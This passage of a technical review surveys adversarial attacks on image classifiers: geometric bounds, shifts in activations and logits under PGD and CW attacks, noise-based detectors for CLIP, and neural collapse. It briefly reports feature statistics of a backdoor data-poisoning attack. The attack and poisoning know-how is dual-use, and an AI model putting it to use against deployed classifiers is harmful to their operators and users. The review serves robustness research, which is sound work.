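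But a squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, which is four times the largest $L_2$ length that an 8/255 budget allows. The ellipsoid model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but does not explain why real attacks can be so small.

The dimension estimate also depends partly on distance. Strictly speaking, the region has all 3,072 dimensions in any network with continuous outputs, because a confidence just above the threshold stays above it under a small enough change in any direction. The participation ratio measures how the samples spread. They start as noise, which spreads evenly over every direction, so if the gradient has to move them only slightly, they will still look like noise and score near the maximum. A high ratio may therefore be a consequence of the region being close, rather than the cause. This also makes it harder to interpret the finding that, across 18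 networks, more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions.

### Does high dimension make attacks inevitable?

A more general argument blames the data. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator $g$ produces every image from a vector $v$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. The space of these vectors is a latent space too, but it belongs to the generator and not to the classifier. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L_g$ and no class covers more than half of the images, then for any classifier whatsoever

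$$P(r \le \eta) \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L_g^2)}$$

where $r$ is the distance to the nearest generated image with a different label. At $\eta = 2L_g$ the right-hand side is 83%.

The proof uses the fact that, of all the ways to cut a Gaussian distribution in half, a flat cut leaves the fewest points near the boundary. Even with a flat cut, about 95% of points lie within two units of the boundary. That figure doesn't depend on $d$, while the typical length of $v$ grows like $\sqrt{d}$, so two units is a fifth of the typical length at $d=100$ and a fiftieth at $d=10{,}000$. If images are scaled to the same typical length as $v$, a perturbation of length $2L_g$ is small relative to the images unless the generator stretches distances a great deal.

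When the generator stretches all distances equally, a flat boundary reaches the limit. If the true classes also meet at that boundary, the classifier makes no errors and the overlap is zero, but almost every image is near the boundary because there is no gap between the classes. So even the best possible classifier can have zero overlap and poor robustness.

The argument depends on its generator, because a generator that jumps between classes can leave gaps and weaken the bound. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the theorem would also apply to human vision. If people are robust to small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space.

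Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked the assumptions of a related theorem by Shafahi and colleagues. It applies to classes spread over the cube of possible pixel values and gives the probability that an image is either misclassified already or open to an attack with mean squared change $\gamma$ per pixel value:

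$$P \;\ge\; 1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n\gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}$$

Here $U$ is the maximum of the class's probability density. If $U$ stays bounded as the number of pixel values $n$ grows, attacks become inevitable. If the class occupies a volume of only $e^{-\lambda n}$, then $U$ must be at least $e^{\lambda n}$, and the bound is useless unless $\pi\gamma$ exceeds $\lambda$.

They estimated $\lambda$ by fitting a box around each class in three image datasets, after using flips, rotations and similar changes to produce at least 30,000 images per class. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. Typical values of $\gamma$ lie between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, so the theorem places no limit on robustness for such data. Most of the shrinkage is common to all the images, since $\lambda$ for the whole seed dataset was already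 2.31 at the larger size. Small class volumes don't guarantee wide gaps between classes, and a robust classifier needs both.

Attacks became easier at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on images from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, using four architectures, with or without defences such as adversarial training. They measured the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network at each size on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As resolution increased, this change fell about 6-fold for photographs of food, 15-fold for seeds and more than 20-fold for AI-generated images.

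"Easier" here refers to the change per pixel value. The total $L_2$ length, $\sqrt{n\gamma}$, rose in all three datasets, from about 2.9 to 4.6 for seeds, 2.0 to 5.2 for food and 0.9 to 1.2 for the generated images. The larger images would therefore count as slightly harder to attack under a fixed $L_2$ budget. The per-pixel measure is arguably fairer, because the distance between two given pictures also grows with resolution.

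Targeted attacks followed a similar pattern. Reaching a chosen class took 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack on the smallest seed images and 2.3 times on the largest. On the generated images, however, the ratio rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9. An attacker can therefore choose the target class by making a moderately larger change to the images.

Fooling Tanay and Griffin's linear digit classifier took about the same change per pixel at both resolutions, whereas fooling the deep networks took far less at the higher one. The comparison is rough, because enlarging a small digit adds no new detail and shrinking a photograph removes some. Still, it suggests that having more dimensions is not enough on its own to make attacks easier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks themselves.

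## Measured distributions of outputs and activations under attack

In real networks, attacks narrow the distribution of activations along some directions and stretch it along others. The studies that measured this used different networks, layers and statistics, so results that seem to disagree may describe different quantities.

### Narrower in some directions, wider in others

*Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) compared clean and perturbed photographs inside a VGG network, a standard image classifier of the time. It used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and perturbed 4,000 of them. The attack, named L-BFGS after its optimiser, searches for a small change that makes the network output an arbitrary wrong label. It fooled the network on every perturbed image, with confidence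 above 90%.

They recorded the activations of the first fully connected layer, just before the penultimate layer, and applied principal component analysis. They then divided the values on each component by the standard deviation of the clean inputs, so the clean inputs have a standard deviation of 1 even on components that originally varied little.

On the first two components, the perturbed inputs lay among the clean ones, mostly near the centre. Across the first 500 to 700 components, they had a smaller standard deviation and smaller extreme values than the clean inputs. Across the last 1,000 to 1,500, both were larger. The clean inputs looked Gaussian on these last components, as expected if each value is the sum of many nearly independent contributions. However, some perturbed inputs lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean.

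A perturbed input can lie in the tight core along one direction and in the long tail along another. Suppose clean inputs have a standard deviation of 10 on the first component and 0.1 on the last, and a perturbed input lies at 5 on the first and 1 on the last. It is half a standard deviation from the centre on the first component and ten on the last. Its distance from the centre is about 5.1, roughly half that of a typical clean input, so a detector that uses plain distance would miss it. A detector that rescales each direction by its standard deviation would flag it.

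These measurements show a wider spread on the last components, but not necessarily heavier tails. In a Gaussian sample of 4,000, the most extreme value typically lies about 3.7 sample standard deviations from the mean. If the attack multiplied a component's standard deviation by 2.7, an input 10 clean standard deviations from the mean would therefore not indicate heavier tails. Li and Li plotted standard deviations and extreme values but gave neither a kurtosis nor a tail quantile, which would help show whether the tails are heavier. A comparison with random noise would also help, because any disturbance that spreads evenly over all components looks largest, in clean standard deviations, where the clean inputs vary least.

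The narrowing on the main components also appears in the logits. A clean image had on average about one class with a logit above 20, while only about one in a hundred perturbed images had any such class. The network was still confident in its wrong labels because the attack lowered the other logits more than the top one, and the softmax depends only on differences between logits. With two classes, for example, logits of 20 and 18 give the higher class a probability of 88%, while 12 and 8 give it 98%.

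This weakening already appears in the first layer of AlexNet, an older and smaller network, where Li and Li found that L-BFGS images produced smaller extreme values than clean images. They suggest that the attack works partly by suppressing strong signals from the original image.

### Logit gaps and logit tails

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) studied the gap between the two highest logits, $\Delta_{12}$, on clean inputs in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*. This gap equals the margin when the network is right, but it is still positive when the network is wrong and the margin is negative.

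They compared these gaps with the adversarial error, the drop in accuracy that an attack causes at budget $\epsilon$. At small budgets, the adversarial error followed a power law, $A\epsilon^B$, with $B$ between 0.9 and 1.3 for FGSM and PGD. This held for linear classifiers, deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some adversarially trained networks, and even a network that had memorised random labels for handwritten digits. At a budget of 0.2/255, a fifth of the smallest step between 8-bit pixel values, every ImageNet network they tested lost 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy.

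Their explanation treats the network as linear over such small distances. If an attack closes the gap at an average rate $\bar s$ per unit of budget, it changes the label of every input whose gap is below $\epsilon\bar s$. With $p(0)$ as the density of clean inputs at a gap of zero,

$$P(\text{label changes}) \;\approx\; P(\Delta_{12}\le \epsilon\bar s) \;\approx\; p(0)\,\bar s\,\epsilon$$

This predicts an exponent of 1. Cubuk and colleagues showed that $p(0)$ is positive if the logits are independent draws from one distribution, and the gaps they measured in trained networks had much the same shape near zero. In more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks at budgets below 50/255, the second-highest class was the first to overtake the top class. A one-step attack aimed at the least likely class gave a larger exponent, between 1.8 and 2.5, so the power law depends partly on the attack.

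Cubuk and colleagues call the region near zero a power-law tail, but it covers the distribution's small values, not its extreme ones, so it isn't evidence of heavy tails. The distribution is over clean inputs, although it predicts what happens under attack.

Any smooth density that is positive at zero gives an exponent near 1, which helps explain the universality. An exponent near 1 means that clean inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. How quickly accuracy falls depends on the product $p(0)\,\bar s$, which can differ greatly between networks with the same exponent.

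Cubuk and colleagues tried to lower $p(0)$ by adding a loss term that rewards confident predictions. This left fewer inputs with small gaps and improved accuracy under attacks that used the network's own gradients, but not significantly under black-box attacks, which don't use them. The improvement may have come from larger logits making the gradients less useful to the attacker, as in the network that Croce and Hein examined.

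Adversarial training changes the logits differently. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compares 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with and without adversarial training. Robust accuracy was measured with the two PGD variants from AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the standard networks had 94.5% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained networks had 74.0% and 41.5%.

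The highest logit had a large mean and a nearly symmetric distribution in the standard networks, but a much lower mean and a long positive tail in the adversarially trained networks. Standard training raised the highest logit for almost all images, while adversarial training raised it for only some. Late in training, this positive skew mostly disappeared on the training images but persisted on the test images.

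A long positive tail is a form of skewness, which is not the same as high kurtosis. The two are related by an inequality that holds for any distribution with a finite fourth moment:

$$\kappa_{\mathrm{ex}} \;\ge\; \mathrm{skewness}^2 - 2$$

Skewness guarantees positive excess kurtosis only when it is above about 1.41. Seguin and colleagues show the skew mainly in plots, so it is still unclear whether the logits are heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

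Logit gaps followed the same pattern. They were large in the standard networks, while in the adversarially trained networks their distribution peaked near zero and they seldom exceeded five. The standard networks had no robust accuracy despite their larger gaps. Within an adversarially trained network, however, images with large gaps were much more likely to withstand an attack. Gap size is therefore informative for comparing images within the same robust network, but it can mislead in comparisons between networks that differ in sensitivity.

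Copying the distribution of a robust network's logits is not enough to make another network robust. Seguin and colleagues used distillation to train new networks on clean images to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained network. These students reached 30.4% robust accuracy without training on any perturbed images. In a variant, the researchers kept each image's logit values from the adversarially trained network but assigned them to classes in the order in which a standard network ranked the classes. Students trained on these targets had 87.86% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The target values had exactly the same distribution in both cases, so the difference must come from which classes got which values.

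Standard and adversarially trained networks also differ in which images they classify with high confidence. When Seguin and colleagues ranked the images of each class by confidence, 11.8% of images differed in rank by more than half the length of the ranking between standard and adversarially trained networks, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. Adversarially trained networks gave higher confidence to images of objects on plain backgrounds, which helps to explain why only some images end up in the long tail.

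### Do attacks widen or narrow the features?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* that attacks make features less varied. (They are not the group behind the Gaussian model of core and spurious properties.) They computed the mean and standard deviation of the activations within each image, so their "feature mean" is a per-image average rather than a class mean.

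Wang and colleagues measured the means and standard deviations of features on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained 18-layer network, averaging over 512 channels. The attacks were CW and 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. Under PGD, the distribution of feature means kept the same centre but narrowed as the number of steps rose. The standard deviations became smaller and more alike across images. The paper presents these results as smoothed density curves without numerical variances, so the direction of the change is clear but its size is not.

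They also offer a proof that the variance of feature means falls "with a high probability". The proof assumes that every perturbed input is a weighted average of clean inputs and that the overall mean stays fixed. These assumptions don't guarantee the result. Suppose six clean images have feature means of −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and an attack changes them to −0.9, −0.9, 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.9. Every new value is a weighted average of the old ones and the overall mean is still zero, but the variance rises from 0.33 to 0.54.

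The weighted-average assumption is doubtful in standard networks. A weighted average of clean points can't lie beyond the most extreme clean point in any direction, but Li and Li found perturbed inputs that lay beyond it on the last principal components. Wang and colleagues make the assumption only for networks that are already somewhat robust, where it may be more accurate. The density curves are therefore better evidence for narrowing than the proof, and they come from a robust network.

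The measurements are compatible. If $h$ contains the 512 channel averages, an image's feature mean is $\tfrac{1}{512}\sum_j h_j$, which is a projection of $h$ onto a single direction. This mean can vary less while $h$ varies more in other directions, just as the main components narrowed and the last ones widened in VGG. The table shows how little the measurements overlap.

| Study | Network | Inputs | Quantity | Finding |
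|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li | Standard VGG, ImageNet | Clean and perturbed | Spread on the first 500 to 700 components | Narrower under attack |
| Li and Li | Standard VGG, ImageNet | Clean and perturbed | Spread on the last 1,000 to 1,500 components | Wider under attack, with some inputs 5 to 10 clean standard deviations out |
| Cubuk and colleagues | Many, standard and adversarially trained | Clean | Gap between the two highest logits | Positive density at a gap of zero |
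| Seguin and colleagues | 18-layer, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Clean | Highest logit | Long positive tail after adversarial training, near symmetry after standard training |
| Wang and colleagues | Adversarially trained 18-layer, CIFAR-10 | Clean and perturbed | Average activation per image | Narrower under attack |

The long tails in the table have separate causes. The attack causes the tail in VGG, since the network stays the same and only the inputs change. In the adversarially trained networks, the tail is present on clean images and comes from training. The VGG tail involves directions that barely affect the label, while the tail in the adversarially trained networks involves the logit that determines it, so neither tail is evidence for the other.

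These distributions all compare different images. Seguin and colleagues also estimated the spread of many perturbed copies of the same image, using a method that measures the size of a cloud of points and how easily a linear classifier can separate such clouds. At a budget of 8/255, the clouds grew quickly in the early layers of non-robust networks. Perturbed copies of one image can thus spread apart even while the average activations of different images become more alike.

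Wang and colleagues believe that the narrowing makes images harder to tell apart, and they built a defence to reverse it by adding random noise to each image's feature mean and standard deviation, which restores some of the lost variance. Against the CW attack, the defence raised the robust accuracy of several adversarially trained networks from almost zero to between 50% and 80%. But CW stops just past the decision boundary, so a little noise can easily push an input back across it, as rounding the pixels did for Steinberg and Munro.

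On AutoAttack, a harder test, one adversarially trained network had 46.82% robust accuracy before the researchers fine-tuned it with the new method, and between 45.41% and 47.10% afterwards across 15 settings. If lost variance were the main reason for the network's errors, restoring it should have helped more, so the loss looks more like a side effect of the attack than the cause of its success.

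### Separating clean inputs from perturbed ones

If attacks change activations in a recognisable way, a detector should be able to distinguish perturbed inputs from clean ones regardless of class. Li and Li did this with more than 99% accuracy using only the last principal components. They acknowledged that signatures found with standard attacks may not hold for attacks designed with the detector in mind. They then switched to simple statistics of the convolutional layers, such as extreme values and quartiles, and reached about 91% accuracy on VGG and 83% on AlexNet.

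In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed the centre of each class after every block of layers and measured the cosine similarity between an input's activations and each centre. A clean input should stay close to one class throughout the network. An attacked input tends to start near its true class and end near a wrong one, so its similarity to any single class, combined across blocks, should be lower. Their detector flags an input when its highest combined similarity falls below a threshold.

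On CIFAR-10, with a PGD variant at 8/255, this detection method flagged 80.28% of perturbed images in a 20-layer network trained to show neural collapse in several late layers. In an ordinary 18-layer network, whose classes were less tightly clustered, it had a detection accuracy of 82.8%. Clustering the clean classes tightly around their means therefore brought no visible benefit for detection.

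Sun and colleagues do not report how often the detector flags clean images, but their accuracy results give a minimum. They classified flagged images with a rule based on the middle layers and the rest with the original network, so only flagged images could receive a different label. Clean accuracy fell from 92.03% to 82.77% in the 20-layer network, so the detector must have flagged at least 9.26% of clean images. The same reasoning gives at least 12.23% for the 18-layer network.

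False alarms at this rate matter when attacks are rare. If one image in a thousand is perturbed, the 20-layer detector would flag, on average, at least 92 clean images and fewer than one perturbed image in every thousand. Sun and colleagues also set the threshold using perturbed images, apparently the same ones they tested, which would somewhat inflate the results.

The middle layers retained some information about the true class. Assigning flagged images to the nearest class centre in three of these layers and taking a vote raised accuracy on attacked images from about 5% in the original networks to 44.17% in the 20-layer network and 46.1% in the 18-layer one. These figures show that an attack can move the final features to a wrong class without erasing the true class from earlier layers. They do not establish that the middle layers are robust, because the attack targeted the final output.

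A different kind of detector adds noise and watches how far the features move. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, tested this on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its features with those of written class names. They define the latent drift of an input as

$$\tau(x) = \lVert F(x) - F(T(x))\rVert_2$$

where $F$ gives the image features and $T$ adds noise or applies some other random change. Their perturbed images came from 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 against the undefended model, which cut its average accuracy on eight datasets from 76.1% to 0.01%.

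Under weak noise, the features of perturbed images drifted slightly less than those of clean images. Earlier work had used this "false stability" to detect attacks. Under strong noise, the features of perturbed images drifted much further than those of clean ones. Malik and colleagues found the same reversal with uniform and Gaussian noise, with attack budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and on ImageNet. Strong changes of colour or geometry also made perturbed images drift more.

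They explain the reversal by supposing that an attack moves features into a small, isolated region. Weak noise leaves them inside it, while strong noise pushes them out and back towards the features of clean images. Vector arithmetic shows why the drift would then be larger. Let $a$ be the shift that the attack causes and $b$ the shift that strong noise causes in the clean image's features. If strong noise removes the attack's effect, the features of both images end up at the same point, so those of the clean image have drifted by $\lVert b\rVert$ and those of the perturbed image by $\lVert b-a\rVert$. When $a$ and $b$ are at right angles, the second distance is $\sqrt{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2}$, which is larger than $\lVert b\rVert$, and it is larger still when they point in opposite directions. In a principal component plot of these shifts, the attack and the strong noise moved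 features to opposite sides.

Accuracy under noise fits this account. Adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every image raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.01% to 60.5%. In the older VGG experiments, Li and Li got a similar effect by blurring attacked images with a 3-by-3 averaging filter. Top-five accuracy rose from almost 0% to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% on the original images. The perturbations are evidently easy to disrupt, and the attacked images still contain much of the information about the true class.

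Strong noise also gave a more useful detector than weak noise. Malik and colleagues used each to decide when to apply an existing defence, which perturbs a suspicious image again to push its features away from where the attack left them. Switching from the weak-noise test to the strong-noise test raised accuracy on clean images from 61.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on attacked images barely changed (69.7% and 69.6%). The strong-noise test did not flag 90.34% of clean images.

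The separation between clean and perturbed images largely disappeared in two adversarially trained versions of CLIP. Both kinds of image drifted by similar amounts at every noise level, and average accuracy under attack was 25.86% in one model and 49.86% in the other. The separation was clearest in the models that were easiest to fool, so it may be a sign of fragility, whereas one might hope that good separation between classes is a sign of robustness.

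### Robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Florian Tramèr proved that a detector that withstands every attack within distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack within $\epsilon/2$. The detector $f$ outputs either a label or a rejection. It withstands attacks on a clean image $x$ with label $y$ if it labels $x$ correctly and outputs either $y$ or a rejection for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

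One can build a classifier $g$ from this system. Given a possibly perturbed image $\hat x$, $g$ searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $f$ does not reject, and outputs the label that $f$ gives it. If $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, the search must succeed, because $x$ is in range and $f$ accepts it. Any image it finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from $x$, so $f$ must label that image $y$. Therefore $g$ is correct on every perturbation of $x$ of size up to $\epsilon/2$.

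The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is correct everywhere within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, one can reject any input if the classifier labels some image within $\epsilon/2$ of it differently. The clean image $x$ passes this test. The midpoint between $x$ and an attacked image up to $\epsilon$ away is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so the classifier labels the midpoint correctly. If it labels the attacked image differently, the test rejects that image.

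The word "nearly" covers the factor of two and the search, which could be far too slow for any real computer. The theorem therefore does not rule out a practical detector where no practical robust classifier exists. It is still useful for judging strong claims. A detector that truly handled 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 would imply that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, even if that classifier were too slow to run.

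## Experiments on where perturbed class means go

Tracking the class means can show which class a perturbed input ends up near, which most of the measurements above cannot do because they pool the classes. The most detailed experiments of this kind start from networks trained long enough to reach neural collapse, where the clean training classes are about as far apart as they can be.

### The four properties of neural collapse

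Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training images. The loss continues to fall in this terminal phase, because cross-entropy reaches zero only in the limit of total confidence. Across seven datasets and three families of network, the penultimate features of the training images approached the same arrangement. For $C$ classes, it has four properties:

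- NC1, variability collapse. Every feature vector approaches its class mean, so $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
- NC2, equal lengths and angles. The centred class means $\mu_c-\mu_G$ approach the same length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-\frac{1}{C-1}$.
- NC3, self-duality. The last layer's weight vectors line up with the centred means: $\frac{w_c}{\lVert w_c\rVert} - \frac{\mu_c-\mu_G}{\lVert\mu_c-\mu_G\rVert} \to 0$.
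- NC4, nearest class mean. The network's label approaches the one that the nearest-class-mean rule gives: $\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h+b_c) \to \arg\min_c \lVert h-\mu_c\rVert$.

The cosine in NC2 is the most negative value that all pairs among $C$ vectors can share. It corresponds to an angle of 120 degrees for three classes, 96.4 degrees for ten and 90.6 degrees for a hundred. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short. In a fully collapsed network, the direction of $h-\mu_G$ determines the predicted label, and its length affects only the confidence, by scaling the gaps between the logits.

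### The early claim that collapse brings robustness

Papyan and colleagues argued that this geometry protects a network against both random and adversarial noise. Part of their case is a theorem. Suppose a feature vector is a class mean plus Gaussian noise of equal variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and no mean may be longer than 1. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the error of a linear classifier falls fastest when the means form a simplex, and then

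$$-\sigma^2\log P(\text{error}) \;\to\; \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{C}{C-1}$$

The theorem assumes noise in feature space with no preferred direction. An attacker changes pixels and chooses the direction, so the theorem does not establish how far a small pixel change can move the features. The simplex arrangement also adds little to the distance between means when there are many classes. With ten classes, the means are only about 5% further apart than means of the same length at right angles.

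Papyan and colleagues also measured robustness during training. For each of the 21 combinations of dataset and network, they attacked 100 test images with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and divided the perturbation's length by the image's length. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, this ratio rose by 0.0252 in the median combination and by 0.2452 on average, so a few combinations must have improved far more than the rest. A network can improve in this way during training and still fail completely at the usual perturbation budgets. The loss and the test accuracy also changed over the same epochs, so the measurement doesn't show that collapse caused the improvement.

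The claim was still repeated in the review *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022), which listed adversarial robustness among the benefits of separating classes in this way. The idea is somewhat intuitive, because a network that maps thousands of very different dogs to one point seems insensitive to its input. But *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) distinguishes collapse, which concerns all the samples of a class, from robustness, which concerns the immediate surroundings of each input, and leaves the relation between the two as an open question.

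The earlier $\tanh$ example showed that classes can tighten around their means with no gain in robustness. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) describes a construction that takes this tightening to its limit. It adds layers to any trained network to turn the predicted label into a vector with a 1 in that class's position and zeros elsewhere. If these vectors serve as the new features, every input lands exactly on one of $C$ points. The paper uses the construction to discuss accuracy on new data, but it applies equally to attacks, because the added layers don't change the predicted label of any image.

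### Attacking a collapsed network

Su and colleagues tested the claim directly in 2023. They trained an 11-layer VGG network and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, well into the terminal phase, with three runs of each. Throughout training, they attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD at 8/255, using the network's current weights, and computed the four properties from the perturbed features.

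Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, added to the images for comparison, barely disturbed the collapse. The curves were hard to tell from those for clean images, even though the noise's typical $L_2$ length on CIFAR-10 is 1.74, the most that the attack's budget allows. The attack reduced accuracy to zero. When the attacked images were grouped by true label, their features neither gathered at their class means nor formed a simplex.

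If the ten centred means have length 1, neighbouring means are 1.49 apart, and a fully collapsed feature vector has to move at least 0.75 before its label changes. The attack moved every image's features at least that far, while noise at least as large as the attack's perturbation barely moved them. The network must therefore be much more sensitive to some input directions than to others. The clean classes were almost as far apart as possible, yet the network had no robustness at this budget, so even extreme clean separability is not sufficient for robustness.

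The loss of structure under true-label grouping is harder to interpret. Suppose an untargeted attack moves half of the cat images exactly to the dog mean and half to the deer mean. The mean of the perturbed cats then lies midway between the two, where there are no cats, and the class appears widely scattered even though every feature vector is at a corner of the original simplex. To find out where perturbed inputs go, one has to regroup them by predicted label.

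### Landing near the wrong class

Su and colleagues found that the perturbed mean of each predicted class pointed in nearly the same direction as that class's clean mean, though the lengths of the perturbed means varied from class to class. For scale, they compare an angle of 11.4 degrees, which is a mark on the scale of their plots and not a measured average, with the 96.4 degrees between clean classes. They call this movement from one class to another "cluster leaping". They argue that this result was not guaranteed, because an untargeted attack only pushes features away from the correct class and need not align them with any other.

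However, a small angle between two means is weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging can produce it. Suppose nine perturbed images are labelled "dog", one from each of the other classes, and each has stopped halfway between its own class mean and the dog mean. Each image is then about 48 degrees from the dog mean, on the decision boundary. Since the ten centred class means add up to zero, the average of these nine images has exactly the same direction as the dog mean and 4/9 of its length.

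Another problem is that an untargeted attack can produce groups of unequal size, and on CIFAR-100 some labels may disappear altogether. Suppose every perturbed CIFAR-10 image landed exactly on a clean class mean, with 55% on one mean and 5% on each of the others. Measured from the global mean of the perturbed images, any two class means would be 79 or 122 degrees apart instead of 96. The test for NC2 would fail even though every image was at a vertex of the simplex. Su and colleagues avoided this in their untargeted experiment by measuring from the clean global mean, but the standard tests for collapse still assume groups of equal size.

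The targeted attack that sends each class to the next in a fixed cycle avoids both problems. It succeeded on every image, so the groups stayed equal in size and each predicted class contained images from only one original class. If the features had moved in a straight line and stopped just past the boundary, each perturbed mean would have been about 48 degrees from the mean of its target class. Instead, the means took on the equal angles of NC2 and lined up with the weight vectors of their new classes, as in NC3. So the features had gone well past the boundary, probably because PGD, unlike CW, keeps perturbing the image after the label has changed. The means still had unequal lengths, and the points did not gather tightly around them, so "leaping" describes the direction of the features better than their position.

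Under the targeted attack, the perturbed airplanes are exactly the images that the network labels as automobiles, so grouping by true label or by predicted label produces the same ten groups under different names. NC1 and NC2 depend only on which images are grouped together, so they are the same for both groupings. The true classes stay far apart while accuracy is zero, as in the earlier example of swapped means.

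Misclassified inputs can be less scattered than clean ones. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) reports feature statistics for data poisoning, in which an attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training images and labels them all as one target class. In a CIFAR-10 network, the clean means of the nine other classes lay 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class's mean. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to 1.1 to 1.8 units and the spread within each class to 0.4 to 0.9 times its clean value. That network had been trained to assign images with the trigger to the target class, whereas adversarial perturbations exploit errors that a network was not trained to make.

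### Robust networks with and without collapse

Su and colleagues then trained networks to be robust. The table compares the results on training images, with perturbed images grouped by true label.

| Training method | Perturbed training images | Clean features | Perturbed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All misclassified | Collapsed | Not collapsed |
| Adversarial | All classified correctly | Collapsed | Collapsed around the same means, less tightly |
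| TRADES | Fitted, with the loss close to zero | Not collapsed | Not collapsed |

Under adversarial training, the angle between clean and perturbed class means first grew and then shrank towards zero. Su and colleagues explain the early growth by noting that the network at first classified clean images little better than perturbed ones, and attacks had few well-formed clusters to disrupt. As the clean clusters formed, attacks moved more features away from them, until the network also learned to fit the perturbed images. By the end of training, a nearest-class-mean rule was robust to attacks on the training images.

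The collapse of the perturbed features is not very surprising, because adversarial training uses the perturbed images as training data and the network fits them perfectly. The clean images gathered around the same means even more tightly, and the reason is less obvious because this method never uses them to update the weights. Training with smaller perturbation budgets gave intermediate results.

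TRADES is an important exception. Both parts of its loss approached zero, but the measure of within-class spread was about ten times as large as under adversarial training, and the class means did not form a simplex. The result also held on CIFAR-100, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and with $L_2$ perturbations. The measure, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B^\dagger\Sigma_W)$, excludes movement at right angles to the class means, so such movement can't explain the extra spread. A network can therefore become robust on its training images without neural collapse.

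Clean collapse is neither sufficient for robustness, as standard training shows, nor necessary, as TRADES shows. A network is robust if perturbed features stay on the correct side of the decision boundaries, whether or not they are tightly clustered. Checking this requires an attack, so one may as well measure robust accuracy directly.

### Training images collapse, test images do not

All of these results come from training images, while robust accuracy is normally measured on test images. Hui and colleagues trained several kinds of network on five datasets until the training loss was close to zero. The ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between class means stayed well above zero on the test images in every case. It did not always become negligible even on the training images, for instance with a VGG network on CIFAR-10.

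Hui and colleagues also argue that full collapse of test images is implausible. If it held for training sets of every size, a network trained on only ten images would have to send almost every new image to the correct class's point. Partial collapse can change in opposite directions on training and test images. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the spread fell on test images and rose on training images, though they caution that longer training might remove the rise.

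Su and colleagues confirmed that collapse does not occur on test images and found that robustly trained networks are further from it. Their adversarially trained networks classified every perturbed training image correctly, but their robust accuracy on test images was below 40%. Late in training, this accuracy rose while the class means moved further from a simplex. The alignment of clean and perturbed means on training images therefore poorly predicted robustness on new images.

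Some researchers doubt that collapse describes ordinary networks at all. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that features measured in deep networks, and in a visual area of the brain, do not support the collapse hypothesis. The choice of images could partly explain this disagreement, since a network can collapse the features of its training images while the features of new images still vary considerably.

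Recent papers favour different geometries. *3D-ANC* (2025), on object recognition from 3D point clouds, still spaces class centres at equal angles to improve robustness. *CCAR* (2026) argues instead for a block-diagonal structure, which stops information from spreading across all feature dimensions and leaves regions that can absorb perturbations. Both impose their geometry through training, so the networks can differ in more than the positions of their class means.

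The two arrangements may also be more similar than they sound. If each class uses its own block of features, the class means are at right angles. If the means are also equally long, subtracting the global mean turns them into an exact simplex, so NC2 cannot distinguish the two arrangements.

According to *CÆNL* (2026), the results of Su and colleagues make robustness "a separate empirical question, rather than a consequence of clean-feature compactness". The usual theory of collapse gives little reason to disagree. Kothapalli explains that many proofs treat the features as free variables, disconnected from the images. These proofs can show which arrangement of features minimises the loss, but Su and colleagues point out that such a model seems unable to describe what happens when an image changes.

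### Drift through the layers

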